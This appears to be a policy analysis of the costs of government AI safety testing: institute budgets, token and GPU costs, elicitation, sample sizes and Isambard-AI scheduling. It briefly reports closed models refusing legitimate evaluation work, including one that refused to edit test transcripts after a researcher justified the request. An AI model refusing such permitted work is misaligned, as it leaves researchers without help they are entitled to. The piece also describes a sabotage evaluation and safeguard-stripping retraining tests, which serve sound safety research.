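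This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because governments pay for many things that also benefit foreigners. According to DSIT, £14 billion of the £38.6 billion that UKRI will spend over four years is for "curiosity-driven research", and anyone in the world can read most published science. That spending would be hard to explain if shared benefits put governments off as much as the calculation implies. Science probably does better because it has organised supporters in the universities, which receive much of the money and defend it.

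The British institute is further evidence that countries don't always wait. A government that runs its own tests learns about dangers early, can ask the questions it cares about most and has results to trade with its allies. A small country with little influence over developers should have a stronger incentive to wait, and may do better to help fund somebody else's institute than to set up its own.

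### Costs that developers absorb

Some of the gap may arise because developers cover part of the cost of testing. When an institute tests an unreleased model on the developer's chips, the developer may supply the computation free. If an institute used £5 million worth of free tokens a year, its budget would understate the cost of its tests by £5 million. A public supercomputer has no developer covering its costs in this way, and nearly all of them appear in public accounts.

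Free access could also hold the budget down over time. Finance officials normally base next year's budget on this year's bills, which don't include access the institute got for free. The shortfall would appear only when a developer stopped co-operating or began to charge, or when the institute wanted to test a model whose developer had never offered access.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University, warned in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that contractors might withhold important services from the US government over a political disagreement. Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business and previously worked in government supercomputing, questioned this in *A critique of the call for public AI*. Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever done so, and could not imagine a successful one trying, because companies outlast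 presidents. This argument is more convincing when the government is a paying customer than when an institute pays nothing and might publish a result that embarrasses the company.

There is little hard evidence on the scale of free access or its effect on budgets. DSIT's plans list the institute's budget as a single line and do not estimate what developers supply.

Free access is not necessarily a sign of neglect either. The company that profits from a model creates the risk, so it seems fair for the company to pay for the computation needed to check the model. A government that accepts the offer saves public money but puts the institute's independence at risk. How much depends on how easily the institute could cover the cost itself.

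### The case for the present balance

The simplest defence of large computing budgets is that the machines are useful. Scientists need them to study materials, proteins and the climate, and Britain's existing ones were old and overbooked. A hospital trust with sensitive patient data may need a machine under British control, regardless of anyone's views on dangerous AI. DSIT and the trade bodies hold this view. On this account, the government isn't neglecting testing when it buys a supercomputer, because the machine meets a separate need.

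This is a good argument against taking the machines away, but a less persuasive one for keeping the testing budget small. DSIT expects private companies to own the vast majority of Britain's computing capacity, because they can sell it. Nobody makes comparable profits from independently finding that a popular model is dangerous. If public money should fund what private investors won't, testing has at least as strong a claim to it as computing, though university research has a strong claim too.

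Another argument is that a country learns to test AI by building it. The Vanderbilt group argued that a government with its own AI staff and systems could judge private companies' products more accurately. The argument has some merit, because people who have trained a model know where its weaknesses are likely to be, and a tester who wants to alter an open-weight model needs many of the same skills as its developer. National programmes for building models could also train people an institute later hires.

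Lockwood called the claim nonsensical, mainly because the government would struggle to get the staff. The claim also fits the United States poorly. Many of the world's leading AI developers are American, yet the American institute has a much smaller budget than the British one. A company's skill at building AI doesn't reach its country's government unless people move from one to the other. A government that wants better testers could train them directly, which would be cheaper than paying for a national model and hoping that some of its engineers move into testing.

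The remaining objection is that staff are the real limit. Lockwood says, "The biggest hurdle is workforce." Experts who can run large AI systems can choose among well-paid jobs, and a government can't solve the problem just by setting aside more money. It needs competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that treats its best people well. Without them, Lockwood expects skilled people to keep leaving government for companies. If this is also true of AI testing, an institute that doubled its GPUs would lack the staff to use the extra ones.

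Lockwood was writing about a proposal for the US government to build its own AI systems from the chips up, which would take many more people than a testing institute. Lockwood also claims no expertise in AI or policy. An institute already has a clear mission, which may make recruitment easier, but it still has to compete on pay.

The British budget figures are weak evidence that the institute could fill its posts. DSIT planned £66 million for it in 2025/26, and the 2026/27 memorandum implies a final budget of £69 million. A department would probably trim the budget of a unit that couldn't fill its posts, but DSIT increased this one. However, a budget isn't a record of spending, and the £3 million increase could have many explanations. Figures for unfilled posts and unused computing time would be much better evidence.

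A shortage of staff does not explain why governments prefer building to testing either. Supercomputers also need scarce specialists, and DSIT responded by paying to train more of them rather than buying fewer machines. A government could likewise pay to train more testers. British budget rules make this fairly easy, since research staff's pay and their computing costs can come from the same capital budget.

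### Ranking the causes by evidence

The best-documented cause is how governments allocate machines, because DSIT admits that it used to prioritise utilisation. The evidence for the related claim about peak speed is weaker, since it is limited to DSIT's targets and its plans to buy differently in future. Both are better explanations for why testers find public machines hard to use than for why testers get less money.

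The political explanation has the second-strongest evidence, although politics is probably the most important influence on the budgets themselves. DSIT openly states its aims of sovereignty and growth, its measures of success match them, and companies lobby for them by name. It is harder to show that any of this kept money from testing, and the October 2026 Budget is a counterexample. The political explanation also includes the idea that countries leave testing to each other, but this is less well supported, given how much they spend on science that anyone can use.

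Budget rules rank third. The mechanism exists, but in Britain the Treasury's treatment of research makes it much weaker for the institute's present work. It may matter more for routine tests and in countries that class research differently. Free access from developers ranks last because nobody has published a figure for it. The staffing objection also ranks near the bottom because it is one experienced practitioner's view of a different kind of programme, though a few published numbers could move it up the list faster than any other explanation.

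## What an evaluation costs

An institute deciding how much to spend on testing needs to know what a test costs. Testers pay for model use by the token, so the most visible part of the bill is a multiplication:

*model use = versions × tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token*

The full cost has four more items:

*total = model use + grading + sandbox machines + human baselines + staff*

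"Versions" covers everything the institute wants to compare, such as successive drafts of an unreleased model, the same model with and without its safeguards, and last year's model. Human baselines are records of how people perform on the same tasks.

A hypothetical institute tests 10 versions on 200 tasks, with 10 attempts at each task, 2 million tokens per attempt and a price of $5 per million tokens. It runs 20,000 attempts, uses 40 billion tokens and pays $200,000. In the table, one term changes at a time.

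| Change to the example | Tokens | Model use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 billion | $200,000 |
| 1 version instead of 10 | 4 billion | $20,000 |
| 400 tasks instead of 200 | 80 billion | $400,000 |
| 40 attempts per task instead of 10 | 160 billion | $800,000 |
| 50 million tokens per attempt instead of 2 million | 1 trillion | $5 million |
| $0.85 per million tokens instead of $5 | 40 billion | $34,000 |

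Doubling any term doubles the cost, but some terms are easier to increase than others. New tasks take people weeks to write, while a tester can raise the token limit 25-fold by changing one number in a settings file.

The price per token is the easiest term to get wrong. At every step, an agent normally sends the model the record of its work so far, so most tokens in a long run are input that the model has already read. Developers charge less for input than for output, and often even less for repeated input. One estimate put a single 100-million-token attempt by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at $12,500. Crosley pointed out in the blog post *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this estimate applies the output price of $125 per million tokens to every token, although input costs $25 per million. If every token were charged at the input price, the attempt would cost $2,500.

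Measured prices for other models are much lower. The British AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two closed models, or 85 cents per million tokens. It estimates $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those two estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the models through other suppliers, so its own bills may have differed. At these rates, the 40 billion tokens in the example would cost $34,000 with Opus, $18,400 with GLM-5.2 and less than $500 with DeepSeek.

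Many attempts end well below their token limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At the example's price of $5 per million tokens, an attempt that used the full limit would cost $250. At AISI's average, 20,000 attempts would cost $200,000, the same as in the original example, even though the limit is 25 times as high.

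### Costs outside the token bill

Grading is almost free when a program can do it. In many security tests, the agent has to find a hidden string of text, and the program checks for a match. Judging whether a model's plan for a laboratory experiment would work takes an expert, or a second model whose judgements an expert has checked. If an expert charged $100 an hour and spent 15 minutes on each answer, grading all 20,000 attempts in the example would cost $500,000, more than twice the cost of using the model.

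Sandbox machines are usually cheap. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 4,800 attempts to find planted software bugs on one 96-core server without GPUs, which took about 200 hours. If such a server rents for $5 an hour, the machine cost $1,000, compared with $2,288 for model use.

Tests of AI research skill are an exception, because the agent needs GPUs for its own experiments. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists a budget of about $123 for RE-Bench and $466 for PaperBench, apparently per task. RE-Bench also needs 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, or about eight large GPUs, for 8 to 32 hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the shortest run adds $128, roughly doubling the cost.

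Human baselines are expensive for the tasks that matter most. AISI estimates that its simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", would take an expert about 20 hours. Paying three experts $150 an hour would cost $9,000, about as much as a hundred attempts by Opus 4.6. The expense may explain why AISI has so few baselines for long tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives expert timings for over a third of the institute's shorter, self-contained cyber tasks and estimates for the rest. Only six of those tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. But AISI can reuse a baseline for as long as it keeps the task secret and in use, which spreads the cost over many models.

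Staff can easily cost more than everything else. Four people who each cost an institute $200,000 a year would add $200,000 over three months, as much as the tokens in the example. Most of the published figures below exclude staff costs.

### What evaluators have paid

The OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard, records what it costs to run different models with the same agent software. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, took the following figures from it in June 2026. Each is the cost of having one model attempt every task once.

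| Test | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 500 | $715 | $760 | $935 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests that expose a bug) | 500 | $735 | $460 | $810 |
| Commit0 (writing software libraries) | 54 | $674 | $300 | $64 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 165 | $1,305 | $122 | $297 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repairs that involve images) | 517 | $2,270 | $1,453 | $641 |

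The 15 passes cost $11,541 in total, or about $2.20 per attempt. Ten attempts per task would bring the total to around $115,000. These figures exclude repeats and any work on improving the set-up.

The choice of model can affect the cost more than the number of tasks does. Claude 5 cost over ten times as much as GPT-5.5 on GAIA and over ten times as much as Gemini on Commit0, but none of the three was the cheapest on every benchmark. An institute can't budget reliably for a new model from its price per token, because it doesn't yet know how many tokens the model will use.

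Jing and colleagues paid much less, about 48 cents per attempt. They tested eight models on 100 problems, with three runs for each of two sets of instructions, and the 4,800 attempts cost $2,288. They later spent about $1,750 more, mostly on Claude Opus 4.8. Neither sum covers problem design, pilot runs or a set of instructions they discarded. Some of the later money was wasted because a fault in their testing software stopped agents mid-task, and the team had to exclude 106 of 1,500 attempts, or 7 per cent. Institutes should probably allow for similar losses, especially when they test a new model in a hurry.

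*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports the cost of running AI agents on 39 hacking challenges, three times each, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. The 117 attempts cost $42.47 for GPT-5.5, which solved 94 per cent, and $94.58 for Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 76 per cent. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86 per cent for $48.88. It cost more than GPT-5.5 despite its cheaper tokens because it made an average of 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. These figures cover only model use, not servers, storage or reviewers' time.

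Tests on unsolved mathematics are among the more expensive evaluations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave five models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000, or nearly the full $300 per problem, because the model used up its budget on almost every problem it failed to solve.

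Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, including the original run, Astra solved five problems at a cost of over $220,000. The extra $200,000 or so produced three more solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calculates spending at standard public prices, so a tester with free access or a discount would pay less for the same work.

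Apart from the mathematics, these are small sums for a government. Running one software test once costs hundreds or a few thousand dollars, even with a leading model. AISI's standard comparison of cyber skills uses 70 tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At 85 cents per million tokens, the comparison costs at most $744 per model.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

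A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to draw out everything a model can do, by improving its instructions, tools and scaffolding or giving it more tokens and more tries. It matters a great deal in safety testing, because a criminal will also keep adjusting the set-up until the model does what they want.

When Jing and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 only to write a test that exposed a fault, it found 39 per cent of the planted bugs, among the worst results of any model. When they told it which testing tool to use and asked it to check everything in the software's documentation, it found 81 per cent, close to the best result. The model was already capable of the higher score, but under the vaguer instructions it usually stopped after finding one bug. The better elicitation also raised the cost of a pass over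 the 100 problems from about $57 to $155.

Detailed instructions don't suit every model; with them, the share of bugs Grok 4.1 Fast found fell by 8 percentage points. A tester therefore has to try several set-ups on each new model, which increases the number of versions in the formula. Shi and colleagues note that developers may run a test dozens of times while adjusting an agent. Twenty-four passes over SWE-bench Verified with Claude 5 would cost about $17,000 before the final measurement.

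Tools can matter as much as instructions. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model in the comparison had solved. Epoch thinks the likely reason is that only ChatGPT Agent had web search.

Refusals also hide a model's ability. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 hacking attempts set by Kassianik and colleagues and scored zero, at a total cost of $1.64. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9 per cent at first and 87 per cent after OpenAI verified the testers' account, although other things may have changed between the two runs. The 9 per cent score would be a reasonable measure of the safeguards that an ordinary customer meets, but it would badly understate what the model could do for somebody who got past them.

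### How scores rise with the token budget

AISI has the best evidence on how much the token limit affects a test of dangerous abilities. In its cyber tests, each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI ran this work alongside the security company Irregular, which limited the number of steps rather than tokens and found a similar pattern.

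As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds around 5 points. At that rate, another 25 points would take a further 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. The success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, but while the pattern holds, steady gains require exponential growth in the token budget.

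Raising the token limit also lets models manage longer tasks. AISI measures this as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model succeeds at 80 per cent of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizon of the most capable models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. One model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

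The 14-hour figure is doubtful because it extrapolates beyond the longest task in AISI's suite, which takes 12 hours. AISI had earlier said that removing the 2.5-million-token cap made horizons impossible to calculate, because the models succeeded at almost everything. Even so, the smaller budget clearly gives too low an estimate.

Token limits affect long tasks most because they need more tokens. Across AISI's cyber tasks and software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. An agent used thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on an hour-long task. On the same pattern, a week of human work would take billions. No model that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the test had stopped at 10 million, no model would have carried out the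 whole attack, and an official reading the report could have concluded that the models were incapable of it, when the testers had not paid for enough tokens.

At 85 cents per million tokens, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2. A test with that limit measures roughly what an attacker could do for $2 per attempt. Real attackers can spend more, and the cost of a given attack will fall as tokens get cheaper.

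AISI has a good reason to keep a 2.5-million-token limit in some tests, since it makes new models comparable with old ones. But tests with such a low limit are a poor way to decide whether a model is safe to release. AISI now tests models at several token budgets and reports how the score changes, which serves both purposes but costs more. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a fixed limit is likely to become more misleading over time.

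Epoch AI's mathematics runs show the same issue with a dollar limit. GPT-6 Astra solved three extra problems at a cost of $363 to $1,384 each, above the official test's $300 limit. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI had recorded solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Astra's 3 per cent score in September was accurate at $300 per problem, but it was a poor guide to what AI could solve two months later with a newer model or more money.

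More tokens don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack, and help little when it gets no feedback. If so, a test of written advice about viruses may need far fewer tokens than a hacking test. Results from Kassianik and colleagues' defensive tasks only partly support this. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained less than one percentage point when its spending limit rose from $2.10 to $4.20, but GPT-5.5 gained 7 points when allowed to spend more than 80 cents.

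Irregular has proposed choosing the token limit by measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. With a very low limit almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. Raising the limit lowers the cost per success until the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The limit with the lowest cost per success is good value for measuring ordinary ability, but it may be too low for a safety test, because a hostile government might be willing to pay ten times that cost for an attack that works.

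### How many attempts are enough

Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so measuring a success rate takes repeated attempts. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish it. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

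Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the newer version is twice as good. The standard 95 per cent interval for the true success rate is about 11 to 60 per cent for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 31 to 83 per cent for 6 in 10. If both versions had the same true rate of about 45 per cent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

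The number of attempts needed to tell two rates apart follows from a standard formula:

*n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²*

Here *n* is the number of attempts for each model, *p* and *q* are the two true rates, and *m* is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 30 and 60 per cent, the top of the fraction is about 3.78 and the bottom is 0.09, so each model needs about 42 attempts, whereas AISI made ten.

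At Opus 4.6's price of $85 per attempt, 42 attempts would cost $3,570 per model, which is easily affordable. At $2,500 per attempt, the figure if all of Mythos Preview's tokens are priced as input, the same 42 would cost $105,000. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 30 per cent versus 40 per cent, takes about 356 attempts per model, which would cost over $30,000 even at the Opus price.

Ten failed attempts can't show that a model is unable to do something. A model with a 10 per cent chance of completing an attack will fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26 per cent, and ruling out rates above 5 per cent takes 59 failures in a row. An attacker who can try repeatedly without getting caught needs only one success, so even a model with a low success rate may be dangerous.

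AISI gets more information from each attempt by counting the steps completed. Mythos Preview finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. This average includes progress made in failed attempts, so it can often separate two models with fewer runs. The newer Mythos version also completed AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. Together these results make a real improvement likely, although 6 in 10 against 3 in 10 would not establish it by itself.

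Repeating the same tasks eventually stops being useful. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on its FrontierMath problems 32 times, and it solved only one problem that hadn't already been solved in some other run. Similarly, more attempts at "The Last Ones" would give a better estimate for that network but wouldn't help much in predicting results on a hospital's or a bank's. Testing on more networks would help, but building them costs far more than another 42 attempts.

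The ranges may also exaggerate the danger in one respect, because they have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. More runs on the same range wouldn't answer that question.

### When testing is cheap compared with training

Training a leading model costs far more than most tests of it. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1, which would have cost about $62 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, excluding staff, failed experiments and data. The $200,000 example is about 0.3 per cent of that, and a sum the size of Epoch's $220,000 is about 0.4 per cent. Even the $5 million version, with 50 million tokens per attempt at the full $5 price, is only about 8 per cent. Leading models since Llama 3.1 have probably taken more computation, which would make testing an even smaller share of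 the training cost.

A developer that spends this much on a model can hardly claim that it can't afford the tokens for a thorough test. Testing costs more relative to training for small models. A company that adapted an existing open-weight model with 50,000 GPU-hours, the limit of Europe's fast-lane awards, would spend $100,000 on chips at the same rate, half the cost of the $200,000 test. Anyone can modify an open-weight model for much less, and hundreds of people may do so. No institute could run the full set of tests on every modified version.

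Public institutes also have much smaller budgets than developers. Running the $200,000 example every month would cost $2.4 million a year. That is about 3 per cent of the British institute's £60 million budget, at $1.30 to the pound, and nearly a quarter of the American institute's budget of about $10 million a year.

Both institutes might be unable to afford a similar programme with the most expensive models. If an institute made 20,000 attempts with a model priced like Mythos Preview, and each used its full 50 million tokens, one round of tests would cost $25 million at the input price of $25 per million tokens. That is almost a third of the British institute's annual budget and two and a half times the American one's. Discounts for repeated input would reduce the bill, as would attempts that finish early, perhaps by a large factor. But an institute that has to pay the public price would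 still have good reason to cut the number of attempts or the token limit, and either cut would make it more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

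## How much GPU capacity red teaming needs

An institute needs to own or rent GPUs mainly for testing open-weight models, and the number depends mostly on the model's size. A very large model might need 16 GPUs for ordinary testing and over ten times as many for some retraining tests. Demand is also uneven, so a machine big enough for an average month can be far too small for a busy one.

### Sorting the work by hardware

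| Work | Whose GPUs | Rough number for the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a closed model | The developer's or its cloud supplier's | None |
| Having a closed model run AI experiments | The developer's for the model, the institute's for the experiments | 1 to 8 per agent |
| Running an open-weight model | The institute's, owned or rented | 1 for a mid-sized model, 16 for a very large one |
| Retraining an open-weight model | The institute's, owned or rented | From slightly more than for running it to over 175 |
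| Studying a model's internals | The institute's, owned or rented | As for running it, plus a lot of storage |
| Running attacker and grader models | Either | None, or 1 upwards |

AISI has done at least one substantial piece of red teaming almost entirely on other organisations' chips. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four closed models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. Another copy of one of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acted as the evaluator. It simulated both the user and the output of the tested model's tools, so the researchers didn't have to build the company's computer systems. They found no confirmed sabotage.

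AI Tech Connect, a trade site, reports that AISI ran this study on Isambard-AI, which it calls the institute's "primary evaluation rig". The paper does not support this. Souly and colleagues never mention Isambard-AI, and the closed models could run only where Anthropic and OpenAI permitted. At most, the supercomputer could have run the surrounding software, or perhaps a model that graded the results. The site also gives the evaluator as Sonnet 4.6 rather than 4.5. The hardware error is more serious because the site cites the study as an example of how a public supercomputer makes testers independent of developers' machines.

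Some tests of closed models, such as RE-Bench, need the tester's own GPUs. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, including closed ones such as Claude Opus 5, to find cheap ways of processing millions of product listings and documents. The models ran on their suppliers' machines, but each agent also had its own GPU for up to ten hours, which it could use to train a smaller model for the job. The 60 runs used at most 600 GPU-hours. This was a test of ability rather than red teaming, but the hardware would be similar.

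An attacker model writes the prompts or plays a part in the test, and a grader model judges the results. Either can run on the institute's own chips or on a developer's servers. When both are closed models, as the evaluator was in AISI's study, the institute only has to buy tokens. But closed models sometimes refuse such work. Souly and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format the descriptions of their test scenarios, and that a preview version of Opus 4.5 refused to edit test transcripts even after a researcher justified the request in writing. An open-weight attacker on the institute's own chips can refuse too, but the institute can retrain it, keep the same version for years and avoid sending its prompts to a company whose model it may be testing.

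When an institute retrains an open-weight model to test its safeguards, it records how much extra training the safeguards withstand. The least demanding method trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, which takes little more memory than running the model. Full retraining adjusts every parameter and needs far more memory.

To study a model's internals, researchers record the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs and look for signs that, for example, it is concealing something. This takes about as many chips as running the model, but the recordings can be very large. If a model has 60 layers and each passes on 7,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording everything would take 840 kilobytes per token, or 840 terabytes for a billion tokens. The larger part of Isambard-AI has about 27,000 terabytes of storage, according to the talk *Status of UK AI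 Supercomputing* (Alam, 2025), so this recording would fill about 3 per cent of it. Researchers would normally keep only a sample.

### Memory for one very large model

GPUs can't run a model quickly unless its parameters are in their memory. An open-weight model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,050 gigabytes. Each GPU in Isambard-AI has 96 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone need 11 GPUs.

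The GPUs also need working memory, mostly to hold the text each agent has read and written so far. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer run by the University of Bristol, has four GPUs in each server, or node. Three nodes would hold the parameters with about 100 gigabytes to spare, and four would leave 486 gigabytes. If each agent needed 5 gigabytes, three nodes could serve 20 agents at once and four could serve 97. The fourth node adds a third to the cost but allows almost five times as many agents, so four nodes, or 16 GPUs, is a sensible allowance.

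Running a model on 16 chips for a year uses 140,160 GPU-hours. That is about 0.3 per cent of what Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips can supply, so 1 per cent of the machine could run three such models all year. Outside researchers would find this harder. One of the AIRR's public access routes offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, according to SETsquared's *Applications open for Bristol's Isambard-AI* (2025), enough to run the model for 26 days.

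The number of bytes per parameter matters as much as the number of parameters. At two bytes each, the same model would need 22 chips for its parameters alone, and at half a byte it would need six. A tester could save chips by compressing a model, but compression can change how the model behaves, and an attacker may be using the original. Testing the version the developer published is safer.

Full retraining takes much more memory because the chips must store a correction for every parameter and a running record of past corrections. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, which comes to 16.8 terabytes for this model, or 175 chips. Suppose the model uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, as some models of this size do, and the tester trains it on 100 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or roughly 19 billion billion in total.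 At 400 trillion operations a second, one chip would need 13 hours, and 175 chips could in theory finish in about five minutes. In practice, loading the model, saving copies and repeating failed runs would take much longer, so the tester would need the chips for hours rather than weeks.

### Turning tokens into GPU-hours

The memory calculation gives the smallest number of chips that can run a model, but how long a test takes depends on throughput, the number of tokens the chips process each second. In its tutorial *Distributed vLLM Inference*, BriCS measured throughput on Isambard-AI for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model whose parameters fill about 70 gigabytes. Four chips in one node handled 35,818 tokens a second, half of them input and half output, while eight chips in two nodes handled 20,989.

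The model ran slower on more chips because BriCS split every layer across them. The chips had to exchange results many times for each token, and messages between nodes take longer than messages within one. BriCS adds that the test may not have sent enough work to keep eight chips busy. Since this model fits on one chip, a tester with eight chips would do better to run a separate copy on each node, which should process about 71,600 tokens a second, over three times as many.

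A model with a trillion parameters has to span several nodes, so some of these delays are unavoidable. BriCS suggests comparing the method it used with another, in which each chip holds whole layers and passes its results to the next chip. The last two rows of the table use two assumed speeds for the 1.05-trillion-parameter model, because BriCS hasn't published a measurement for a model that large. The workload is the same 40 billion tokens as in the earlier $200,000 example.

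| Model and chips | Tokens per second | Time for 40 billion tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B on 4 chips, measured | 35,818 | 13 days | 1,240 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on 8 chips, measured | 20,989 | 22 days | 4,240 |
| 1.05 trillion parameters on 16 chips, assumed | 20,000 | 23 days | 8,900 |
| 1.05 trillion parameters on 16 chips, assumed | 5,000 | 93 days | 35,600 |

Even the slowest case in the table would use less than a tenth of 1 per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. But it would take 93 days, which is much too long if the results have to influence a release. To finish in two weeks, the tester would need about seven copies of the model, running on 112 chips.

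These speeds are only a rough guide to testing agents. BriCS sent the model random text in requests of equal length, with 512 running at once. A real agent resends earlier text at every step, and a well-configured server can reuse its work on that text, which would raise the speed. But long records take up working memory, so fewer agents can run together, and the chips may sit idle while agents wait for their tools.

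A single agent can work only as fast as one copy of the model generates its tokens. In the four-chip test, each request produced a new token about every 27 milliseconds, or 36 a second. If a larger model took 100 milliseconds per token, an agent would need almost 28 hours to write a million tokens.

### Several models in one month

An institute can't spread its work evenly over the year, because developers choose when to release models. Pre-release deadlines arise most often with closed models, for which the developer has to supply most of the chips. The institute's own GPUs matter when a developer offers early access to an open-weight model, or when the tests rely on the institute's attacker and grader models. If an open-weight model is released without warning, any delay in testing extends the time the public has the model before the government knows what it can do.

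Suppose an institute tests 12 large open-weight models a year, and each test takes 16 chips for two weeks. At 20,000 tokens a second, each test can process about 24 billion tokens. The year's work comes to 64,512 GPU-hours, equal to 7.4 chips running continuously all year. If the institute bought only enough chips for average use, it would have eight, too few to load one of the models.

With 16 chips, the institute could test one model at a time and would be busy for 24 weeks of the year. If four models arrived on the same day, each three weeks before its release, it would finish them after two, four, six and eight weeks, and only the first result would come in time. To finish all four before release, it would need 64 chips, which would be busy for less than 12 per cent of the year.

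Four models on one day would be very bad luck, but even ordinary chance causes long delays. If models arrive at random and each test takes the same time, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait for a single set of chips:

*average wait = length of test × busy share ÷ (2 × idle share)*

| Models per year | Share of the year busy | Average wait before a two-week test starts |
|---|---|---|
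| 12 | 46 per cent | 6 days |
| 20 | 77 per cent | 3.3 weeks |
| 24 | 92 per cent | 12 weeks |

Doubling the number of models multiplies the wait by 14. With 24 models a year, the chips would be nearly fully used, but most of the results would arrive after the models had been released. At 95 per cent utilisation, which managers of a shared supercomputer might aim for, the average wait would be 19 weeks.

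With a three-week window, a test is late if it waits more than a week to start. At 12 models a year, this would happen to about 32 per cent of models with one set of chips and about 3 per cent with two. The second set would prevent most late tests, but the chips would be idle 77 per cent of the time. Developers probably don't release models at random. If they respond to each other's launches, releases will cluster more than the formula assumes and waits will be longer.

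The institute could also keep one set of chips and rent a second whenever a model arrived while the first was busy. On the same assumptions, it would rent for nearly four models a year and use about 20,000 rented GPU-hours, compared with 140,000 for keeping a second set all year. No test would have to wait, as long as a supplier could provide 16 suitable chips at short notice. That may be hardest just after a major release, when everyone else's demand has also risen, which is a reason to arrange the capacity in advance.

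### Waiting and time limits on Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI has far more chips than any of these examples need, but testers may have to wait to use them. Like most supercomputers, it uses batch scheduling, in which users request chips and time for a job and a program starts the job when enough chips are free. Most of the detailed rules BriCS has published for ordinary users suit projects that run steadily for months. The AISI track may work differently, since DSIT has promised the institute dedicated capacity.

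According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, BriCS treats all users equally and tells them to take a job's predicted start time as "a rough hint rather than a promise". A tester with a three-week window would therefore get no priority over a materials scientist with a year.

Short jobs can start sooner in a separate interactive pool. BriCS's *Job scheduling* page allows each user up to 16 GPUs there for up to eight hours, at a 50 per cent premium. Sixteen GPUs are just enough for the 1.05-trillion-parameter model, so a tester could use the pool to check that it loads and try a few dozen prompts. However, BriCS limits each user to one running job in the pool and forbids large volumes of work. BriCS's *Resource Management Model* also prioritises quick access to small amounts of computing over keeping the whole machine busy, which is better for testers than the policy that DSIT criticised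 in past allocations.

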